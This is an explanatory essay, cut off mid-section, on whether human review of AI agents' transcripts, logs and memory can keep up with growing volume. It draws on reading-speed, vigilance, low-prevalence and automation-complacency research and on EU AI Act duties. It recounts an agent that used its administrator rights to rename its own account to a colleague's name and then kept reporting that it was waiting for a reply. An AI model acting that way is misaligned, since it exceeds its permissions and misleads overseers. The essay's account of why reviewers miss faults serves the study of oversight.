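# Whether human review of AI memory and logs survives growth in volume

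## What AI systems record and how much a person can read

In human review of AI records, people read what an AI system has done, or is about to do, so that they can catch and correct errors and misconduct. Companies that run AI systems rely on it, and European law will soon require a version of it. A person can read a chatbot conversation in a few minutes. But more and more work now goes to AI systems that run unsupervised for long periods and leave far longer records, and it is unclear whether anyone can read them fast enough to keep up.

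The AI systems discussed here are agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe this process as a loop in which the language model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. Reviewers work from the text that each turn of the loop leaves behind.

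### One run and its records

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex, and for the remaining 81 turns wrote that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

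The transcript, which some papers call the "trajectory", is the full record of such a run: instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results. This one has 201 events, 98 of them actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A log is any automatic record of what a system did, so the transcript is a log, and so is a chat server's entry noting that an administrator changed a display name. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. A reviewer would look there for an explanation of why the agent renamed an account instead of searching the staff directory.

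Persistent memory is information an AI system stores in one session and uses in later ones. This agent could write and revise such notes as it worked. If it had falsely noted that it had already contacted Alex Turner, a later session would have started from that error, and the record of the events that disprove it would have been in another file.

Developers measure all this text in tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

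### Four jobs called review

People use the word "review" for at least four jobs, and growth in volume does not hurt them all equally.

One form of review is for a person to approve an action beforehand. A harness can stop at a checkpoint and pass the proposed step to that person, which is a form of escalation. Someone who saw a request to rename an administrator's account might well have refused it. Each request is quick to read, but the agent has to wait for an answer, and 98 actions could mean 98 requests.

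Reading records afterwards means opening a transcript with no particular suspicion and looking for anything wrong. The reader doesn't know where to look, so the work increases with every token.

Investigating a known incident requires much less reading. If someone reports a second Alex Turner in a chat, for example, the investigator can search the logs by name and approximate time. As long as the logs were kept, having ten times as many makes the search slower but adds little to what the investigator has to read.

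A reviewer checking an AI system's memory reads stored notes rather than a record of events. The reviewer has to decide whether each note is true and whether it should be there, and there may be no bad action to find.

Growth in volume most directly threatens the reading of logs afterwards, and there is decent evidence that this reading is worth doing. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the transcript contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors started at a median of 18% of the way through the run, while the visible failure typically came much later, so a reviewer who opens only the last few pages will mostly see symptoms of the original error.

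Wang and colleagues used a separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rather than a person to read each transcript, and their budget limited them to 96 records. The study is therefore good evidence that the transcripts contain the clues, but weaker evidence that a tired person would find them.

### Coverage, hit rate and delay

Somebody will always read something, so "survival" needs a stricter meaning than that. Three quantities give it one. Coverage is the share of records that a reviewer, human or AI, examines. Hit rate, which statisticians also call recall, is the share of faults in the examined records that the reviewer notices. Delay is the time between a fault and its discovery. The first two combine simply:

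chance that review catches a fault = coverage × hit rate

A reviewer who examines 20% of the records and notices 70% of the faults in them catches 14% of all faults, assuming that faulty records are as likely to be examined as any others. If something steers the reviewer towards suspicious records, the share of faulty records examined can be far higher than 20%. Much of the hope that human review can survive growth in volume depends on steering reviewers in this way.

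Review survives growth in the number of records if coverage multiplied by hit rate stays roughly constant and reviewers still find faults soon enough to act on them. How soon depends on the fault. An administrator could restore the renamed account a week later with little trouble, but a week may be far too long to leave a payment to the wrong supplier undiscovered.

A reviewer can also flag records that are fine. The reviewer may be a person or a monitor, meaning an AI model or classifier that examines another AI system's records and flags some of them. The false alarm rate is the share of faultless records that the reviewer flags, and precision is the share of flagged records that contain a fault. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all records that contain a fault. Suppose a reviewer examines 10,000 records and flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the rest.

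| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty records | 100 | 10 |
| Faults flagged (hit rate 90%) | 90 | 9 |
| Faultless records wrongly flagged (false alarm rate 5%) | 495 | about 500 |
| All flagged records | 585 | about 509 |
| Precision | 15% | 1.8% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, and only the fault rate differs. When faults are rarer, the share of flags that point to a real fault falls from one in every six or seven to about one in 57. As an agent becomes more reliable, its faults become rarer in the same way, so if the reviewer's false alarm rate stays the same, more of the follow-up time is wasted on false alarms.

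### The reading arithmetic

The best estimate of reading speed comes from psychologist Marc Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The widely repeated average of 300 words a minute is too high.

Six hours of reading a day is a generous estimate for anyone who also has meetings. At 238 words a minute, that covers about 86,000 words, or 114,000 tokens, so a transcript of one million tokens takes nearly nine working days. A reader at the slow end of Brysbaert's range would need about twelve days, and one at the fast end about seven.

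A reviewer doesn't need to read every word of a transcript, and can skip those 81 turns of waiting in a few seconds. Brysbaert discusses an older theory by the reading researcher Carver, in which readers have several "gears", including skimming at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650. Brysbaert found no evidence for the gears beyond a difference between reading and scanning. Scanning would cut the time needed for the million tokens to a little over three days. It suits an investigator who knows which name to look for, but is little help to someone looking for a fault that nobody has described yet.

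Other things slow the reader down. Carver's rate for material that the reader must learn well enough to pass a test was only 200 words a minute. The averages come from ordinary prose, while a transcript is full of code, file paths and error messages. Checking what the agent did also takes time. To see that it wrote to the wrong colleague, a reviewer has to find out who the right one was, which may mean opening something other than the transcript.

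The estimate of nine days could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. This error matters less because the number of agents can grow by much more than that.

A reader who never makes a mistake has a hit rate of 100%. If one agent produces 114,000 tokens a day, reading them all takes this reader's whole day, and coverage is complete. With ten such agents coverage is 10%, and with a hundred it is 1%. The share of faults caught falls at the same rate, because the hit rate cannot rise any further. Coverage grows only in proportion to the number of readers, so full coverage of ten agents that each produce a million tokens a day would need about 88 full-time readers.

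The reader could instead skip nothing, which appears to preserve coverage but delays review. If agents produce 200,000 tokens a day and the reader gets through 114,000, the backlog grows by 86,000 tokens a day. After 20 working days, the reader is about 15 working days behind, and the backlog is still growing.

### How long the records are in 2026

Transcripts vary too much in length for an average to be very informative. In the larger of the two collections that Wang and colleagues used, the median run had about 10 steps in one part and 33 in the other. They also dropped seven transcripts of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". At six characters a word, counting the space, that cutoff is about 33,000 words, or two hours and twenty minutes of reading at Brysbaert's average. They also cite runs of Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages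 a simulated vending business, that exceed 20 million tokens. Reading that many tokens would take the six-hours-a-day reader 175 working days.

The figures for task length are better known and easier to misread. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

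METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it succeeds half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for 27 hours, and it does not indicate how many pages a reviewer must read. It does indicate how much skilled work a single transcript can represent, and more than three working days of an expert's work is harder to check than an hour of it.

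In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reanalyses METR's data and argues that the doubling time is reliable, since it changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

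Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing that benchmarks of this type badly overstate what agents do in real work. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the benchmark-based horizon for September 2026 at 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. OpenAI's agents can handle longer tasks if a lower success rate is accepted. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that they complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help.

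This argument is somewhat less relevant to a reviewer, because an agent that fails at a long task still leaves a transcript, quite possibly a longer one. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If this is common, a disproportionate share of the longest records will come from runs that went wrong. Reviewers most need to read those records and are most tempted to put them off.

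A reviewing team has to handle the total volume of text, which has grown sharply at OpenAI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, and found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports increases over the same months of 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. These counts cover only what the models write, not the tool results that also fill a transcript.

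Consider a researcher who read every word of that output in November and kept the same reading hours. By June, coverage would be 2%.

Agents running side by side account for some of this. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. If every researcher had stopped their own work to watch one agent in real time, about two thirds of the agent activity would still have gone unwatched.

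At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But people intervene for many reasons, often just to finish the task, so the number of interventions doesn't measure how much of the transcript anyone read.

OpenAI is also an extreme case. Its staff can use as much AI as they want, and Johnston and colleagues warn against treating them as typical. Fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the preceding 28 days. Most organisations are probably still far from a fifty-fold increase. But the largest developers already have too many transcripts for hiring readers to be a serious option. Anthropic has reported an automated scan of 481 million transcripts.

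### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires both record-keeping and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively during use. They must be able to understand its limits, override or stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Under Article 26, deployers (the organisations that use the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system operates, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

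None of the three articles sets a minimum share of the logs that someone must read, or a deadline for reading them. A company could keep every log for six months and appoint a trained overseer who reads almost none of them. It is unclear whether that would count as effective oversight. Technical standards may settle the question, but the EU's standards committee has yet to publish them, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

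These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and all three articles are in those sections. An agent that writes code inside a software company would ordinarily belong to neither group, so these duties may never apply to transcripts like the ones OpenAI's researchers generate.

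## How attention declines over long monitoring and with rare faults

The reading arithmetic assumed that a reader notices as much in the sixth hour as in the first, which psychologists have had reason to doubt since the Second World War. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they monitor for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. A related problem is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, regardless of how long they have been monitoring.

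Long monitoring and rare faults could both lower a reviewer's hit rate, and the low-prevalence effect should get worse as agents become more reliable and faults become rarer. But nearly all of the evidence comes from people watching clocks, lights and pictures, so these predictions depend on how much of it applies to reading.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job to study the problem.

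In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes an experiment in which participants watched a pointer move around a blank white face, one step every second. In 20 minutes, 12 of the 1,200 movements skipped a step, a base rate of 1%, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy in a two-hour experiment fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories in which the size of the decline varied. Detection fell from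 about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

A loss of this size matters, but it is much smaller than the loss from falling coverage. In the earlier example, a reviewer examines 20% of the records and catches 14% of all faults. If the hit rate fell from 70% to 50%, the share caught would drop to 10%. If the number of records instead grew tenfold with no extra reading, it would drop to 1.4%.

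### Which tasks make the decline worse

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, as Klein and Feltmate describe it, pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions to find which tasks produce the largest decline. For each condition, See and colleagues measured how much observers' ability to tell signals from other events fell between the first and last periods of the watch, then divided that fall by a measure of statistical noise. The average result was 0.73 and the median was 0.55. Observers' ability fell in the vast majority of conditions.

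The event rate, or the number of events of any kind per minute, made a difference. It also mattered whether observers could compare two things in front of them or had to compare what they saw with something they remembered. A third factor was whether the signals were physical changes, such as a slightly brighter light, or symbols, such as a zero among other digits.

The effect of event rate on the decline depended on what observers compared and whether they compared it against memory. When they compared physical changes against memory, the predicted decline rose from almost nothing at the slowest event rate to 1.0 at the fastest. When they compared symbols side by side, it rose from almost nothing to 0.5. When they compared symbols against memory or physical changes side by side, a faster rate made the decline slightly smaller.

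Reading a transcript means comparing symbols, often against memory. In the run from the simulated software company, a reviewer must remember the instruction to ask Alex Turner to notice that the message went to someone else. See and colleagues' results, taken literally, imply that going through such material faster would do no harm, but the experiments used symbols such as blurred digits, so it would be rash to assume the same of reading.

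According to the National Academies review, observers do worse when signals are faint and when they cannot predict when or where the next one will appear. Both conditions can arise in reviewing transcripts, where a fault can be anywhere and often looks like ordinary work. The evidence on complicated tasks is contradictory. In one experiment, people monitored three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. In others, people monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

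### Less able or more reluctant

If a reviewer's hit rate falls from 80% to 60% over a morning, the reviewer may have become worse at telling faulty records from good ones, or may have started to demand more evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory can distinguish between these explanations.

In the version that Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, set out, each event gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. Signals give more evidence on average than non-signals, but the two distributions overlap. The observer picks a threshold and reports anything above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

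d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to report.

The table applies the formulas to 10,000 records, of which 1% are faulty. Both of the later reviewers have a hit rate of 60%.

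| | At the start | Later, more reluctant | Later, less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.13 | 1.53 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Faulty records flagged | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Faultless records flagged | 990 | 297 | 990 |
| Precision | 7.5% | 16.8% | 5.7% |

The reluctant reviewer discriminates as well as before. This reviewer misses 20 more faults but sends on 693 fewer false alarms, which might even be a sensible trade. The less sensitive reviewer also misses 20 more faults and gets nothing in return. (The value of c rises in this case too, even though the reviewer treats faultless records exactly as before. The two averages have moved closer together, which shifts the midpoint from which c is measured.)

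Psychologists have long disagreed about whether observers lose sensitivity or grow more reluctant to report a signal. Two early studies reached opposite conclusions in 1963, and Klein and Feltmate trace the debate from there. By the late 1970s most researchers thought growing reluctance explained most of the decline. A meta-analysis by See and colleagues then found losses of sensitivity in a wide range of tasks. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues replied that many of those losses might not be real, because observers in these experiments raise so few false alarms.

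Suppose an observer's false alarm rate starts at 1 in 1,000. If the hit rate falls from 80% to 60% only because the observer becomes more reluctant to report signals, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 8,500. In a session with 1,000 non-signals, that is roughly a drop from one false alarm to none, which is far too small to measure reliably. If the drop goes unnoticed, the formula makes this reluctance look like a loss of sensitivity.

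Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to watch a stream of words for names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added some names of animals without four legs as decoys, which made false alarms more common. Responses to the targets and decoys showed that people had become more reluctant to report a target but no less able to tell targets from decoys.

Newer experiments have not settled whether people lose sensitivity to targets over time or only become more reluctant to report them. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people watched a stream of images and responded when one stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Over time, their sensitivity fell and their reluctance to respond rose. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner,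 Cook and colleagues, 2026), the same laboratory required an answer for every image, short or long. Reluctance to report a long image rose again, but sensitivity showed no significant change.

Requiring an answer every time also exposes lapses, when the observer gives no response at all. Lapses also became more common, but they did not explain the growing reluctance. McCarley and Yamani had earlier found evidence of growing reluctance, loss of sensitivity and more frequent lapses. When other researchers applied their method to a large set of existing data, however, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. A reviewer can lapse in a similar way by reaching the bottom of a page without taking it in. This is serious because the page still counts towards coverage.

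### Why attention declines

Grier et al. (2003) argue that attention declines during monitoring because the work is hard and uses up limited mental resources faster than people can replace them. They reject the older view that people lose alertness because monitoring is dull and undemanding. People report a high mental workload when monitoring, generally higher than for mental arithmetic. In line with this, more demanding tasks often produce a larger decline. Lack of sleep also makes the decline worse.

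Other psychologists still blame boredom. They think people have plenty of attention left, but it drifts to their own thoughts. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the competing theories, cites evidence for this view too. People in one study did better when they had a second task, and in another they reported more off-task thoughts as the session went on. More engaging tasks have also improved performance.

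A third explanation is that people adjust to how rare signals are, without any failure of attention. People who start a monitoring task tend to expect more signals than there are, so they report too many. As they learn how rare signals are, they report less often, so they make fewer false reports but also miss more real signals. In 1978 Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this adjustment. It would account well for a growing reluctance to report signals, but not for a true loss of sensitivity.

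The explanations favour different remedies. Rest should help if reviewers are exhausted, and more varied work should help if they are bored. Neither will do much if reviewers have merely learned that faults are rare.

Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation is enough and that several causes often operate at once. They accept that low false alarm rates and lapses can make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't, but they think it goes too far to deny that it ever falls. They want researchers to repeat See and colleagues' classification of tasks with better methods. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* also favours a mixture of causes. One experiment found that performance declined on easy and hard versions of a task but not on a moderately demanding one. That would allow both boredom and exhaustion to play a part, but later studies have not always replicated the result.

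### When faults are rare

In vigilance experiments, performance gets worse with time. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues showed that rarity alone can also make people miss more targets. People searching pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of baggage missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading explanation of the effect, in which a searcher has one threshold for how much evidence it takes to call something a target and another for how long to look before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and may also give up sooner. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz confirmed that the evidence threshold is mainly what changes, while sensitivity changes little.

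Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in 2007, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, but let half of the 20 participants press a key to correct their previous answer. Participants looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Without the key, people missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. With the key, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Many people had evidently seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

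Fleck and Mitroff's experiment shows that much of the effect of rarity on misses came from searchers answering in under three seconds. Someone who spends twenty minutes on a transcript is much less likely to make that kind of error, and can scroll back. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity has no effect when searchers can correct themselves, but this is too strong, because each group had ten people and the miss rate still more than doubled between the most common targets and the rarest.

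The effect can also depend on feedback. In several studies that Caruso and colleagues cite, including one on road hazards and one on identifying abnormal blood cells, it appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they were right. In some simpler classification tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report a category as it became rarer. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found a large effect, but they had told participants how rare the targets would be. How rare people expect targets to be seems to matter more than whether they learned it from feedback or from instructions.

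When a transcript reviewer flags a harmless record, an engineer will probably explain why it was harmless, but when the reviewer misses a fault, there may be no sign of it for months. These experiments weren't designed to test this combination of feedback, but it seems likely to make the reviewer more reluctant to flag records.

People may also stop concentrating. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked mind wandering in 60 people as they searched for common and rare targets, and concluded that it was the main reason people missed the rare ones. This explanation of the low-prevalence effect is closer to the boredom theory of vigilance.

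Reviewers may miss rare kinds of fault more often than the overall fault rate suggests. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed a very large number of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had much less practice with the rarest items, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of expectations. It is probably still a fair guide to review, because reviewers also get little practice with the rarest faults. Perhaps 1% of an agent's transcripts contain some kind of fault, but a reviewer may see an agent take a colleague's name only once in a career.

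People do not always miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in missed lesions when they were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Other studies have found such an increase in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *No stone unturned* (Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) found that rarity affects people differently when they have to move things around to search. A transcript reviewer who opens files and follows up references does something similar.

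### From clocks and pictures to transcripts

Hancock, a long-standing critic of vigilance research, argues that the decline in attention is largely a product of the laboratory, where researchers assign artificial monitoring tasks to people who have no stake in them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* answers that studies of automated driving and military surveillance have found similar declines in realistic conditions. Those are fair counterexamples, but drivers and surveillance operators have to keep up with events, unlike someone reading AI memory or logs.

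The signals in a vigilance experiment appear briefly and vanish. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that in medical screening, the image remains until the expert chooses to move on. A transcript remains too, so a reviewer who loses concentration can go back, but only if they notice the lapse. People also perform better in vigilance tasks when they control the pace.

Good evidence from real work is scarce. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline but found only four from real working conditions. Two involved radar, one airport baggage and one mammograms. None covered code inspection or proofreading, the two established jobs most like reading a transcript. Shalev uses proofreading as an everyday example, noting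 that a spelling mistake is easy to spot in one sentence and harder to spot in a long text. That may be partly because a long text has more places to check.

Radiology is therefore the best available comparison, and its results are encouraging. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. Screening detected cancer in 0.82% of the women, so the targets were rare. The share of cancers the experts detected did not fall as they read as many as 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which would take most of them over two hours.

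The experts did speed up during a session, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Two experts read each woman's mammograms, and in one arm of the trial they read them in opposite orders. Both still became quicker and recalled fewer women, so easier cases at the end of a session don't explain the change.

This looks like the reluctant reviewer in the table, except that the reluctance did not reduce the number of cancers detected. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts initially recalled so many women that a stricter threshold excluded only those with minimal signs of cancer. In an earlier Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but cancers detected also fell by 5%.

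A person reading transcripts for an hour or two will probably speed up and flag fewer records. Whether they also miss more faults depends on how many of the faults are borderline. Even a reader who has become reluctant to flag records will likely notice a payment to an unknown account, but they may miss an agent's slightly misleading report of its own test results.

Transcripts may be harder to review than mammograms. An expert reads one woman's images and makes a decision in about a minute, while a long transcript can take days. Radiologists can sometimes sense that an image is abnormal within a quarter of a second, but reviewers probably can't do the same with a record they have to read line by line. Radiologists also know what they are looking for, while transcript reviewers may not. The English data cover sessions of an hour or two, so they don't show that the hit rate would stay steady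 over six hours of reading a day.

Screening research abstracts is closer to transcript review, because the reader has to understand text and most of it is irrelevant. For Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis, one person screened 1,948 articles, including duplicates, and 29 publications (about 1.5%) made it into the final analysis. The reviewer discussed unclear cases with two others, but they would not have seen a relevant study that the reviewer had confidently dismissed, so the procedure gives no estimate of how many such studies there were. Most human review of agents' records also gives no estimate of what the reviewers missed.

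### Breaks, rotation and planted faults

According to a short history of the subject by Noyes, Mackworth's remedies included shorter spells of work, breaks, feedback and amphetamines. In the clock experiment, performance recovered completely after a half-hour break, and even a telephone message encouraging people to try harder improved it sharply. A warning that signals would become more frequent at a certain point had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance.

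Because attention declines during long monitoring, regulators require breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. Employers can get the same result by rotating staff between short spells of monitoring and other tasks.

The evidence from real work is much less favourable to short spells. In the baggage study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, one group of screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes at a time, while the other could stop whenever they chose, up to a limit of 60 minutes. Both groups detected the same percentage of simulated threats. Among the mammography experts, breaks did not improve cancer detection but did increase recalls, and longer breaks increased them more. An earlier paper, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), also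 found a higher recall rate in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

A break therefore seems to make people more willing to flag things. In breast screening that is mostly a drawback, because each false alarm means worry and further tests for a healthy woman. It could be useful in transcript review, where a false alarm may take an engineer ten minutes to check. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend that experts choose the length of their own sessions, which seems a sensible default for transcript reviewers too, at least until someone measures how they perform.

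A different approach is to plant faults. Airport security systems routinely add images of fake threats to X-rays of real bags. This could help by making targets less rare and by measuring how many of them people catch.

Making targets less rare has had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises an attempt by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect with seven different changes to the task, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only change that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches where targets were rare. It also produced more false alarms, and too many false alarms can lead people to ignore what a reviewer flags.

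The planted targets also need to resemble the real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that planted targets with feedback reduced misses, but hardly helped with kinds of target that the researchers had not planted. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* similarly reports that adding targets that do not themselves matter did not stop people from missing whichever kind was relatively rare. Planting fake payments to unknown suppliers might keep reviewers alert to suspicious payments without helping them notice renamed accounts.

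Researchers in some experiments have also made participants more willing to report targets by falsely telling them that they had missed some. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* presents this and stronger motivation as ways to reduce misses. In a mammogram task, however, exaggerated feedback about misses made people report too much. An employer would also have trouble keeping up such a lie for long.

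Planted faults are valuable mainly because they measure what share of faults a reviewer catches. In one undercover operation, airport screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives, which reviewing their paperwork would not have revealed. Suppose a company adds 50 transcripts with known faults to a reviewer's queue, and the reviewer flags 35 of them. The estimated hit rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. Without such a test, the hit rate in the formula "coverage multiplied by hit rate" is a guess.

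If each planted transcript contains about 19,000 tokens, it takes an hour to read at Brysbaert's average speed, so the test takes 50 hours, or more than eight days at six hours a day. Comparing the first hour of the day with the sixth would take much longer, because each hour needs enough planted faults of its own. The 70% applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

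## Why people check less when a system is usually right

Someone reviewing an agent's transcripts knows how well the agent has done so far, whereas people in a vigilance experiment can rely only on what they see. After fifty clean transcripts, the reviewer will probably read the next one less carefully.

Automation complacency is checking a system too little because it is usually right. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. In the run where the agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", a complacent reviewer would never open the transcript, because the agent's earlier runs were fine. A reviewer with automation bias would open it and see that the message went to the wrong colleague, but still accept the agent's statement that it is waiting for Alex to reply.

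Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevent it.

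Parasuraman and Manzey think that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, because attention is central to both. Someone can look directly at evidence against a recommendation without taking it in. This is a problem for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which relies partly on overseers being aware of automation bias. If instructions don't prevent the bias, awareness probably won't do much either.

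### Steady automation in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions.

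An earlier report from the same laboratory, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues' *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), describes the design in more detail and gives results for 24 adults. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four meters drifted away from the centre. The software usually corrected the drift. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press a key. For some participants, the software corrected the same number of drifts in every ten-minute block, 14 of the 16 for half of them and nine for the other half. For everyone else, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next.

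Participants with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that it missed. Those with the steady software did much worse, and the gap grew over the two hours of the experiment. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The participants who had used the steady software improved but never caught up with the others.

People relied on the steady software about as much when it caught nine malfunctions, missing nearly half, as when it caught 14, missing one in eight. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that consistency encourages complacency more than high reliability does, so an agent that fails at a steady rate might make its reviewers complacent even if it fails quite often.

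Participants in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's study who only had to watch the meters caught the software's failures efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. A developer who runs three agents while writing code is in much the same position as the participants who also had to fly the aircraft. A full-time reviewer is closer to those who only watched the meters, and should be less prone to complacency but more exposed to the vigilance decrement.

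### When checking less is correct

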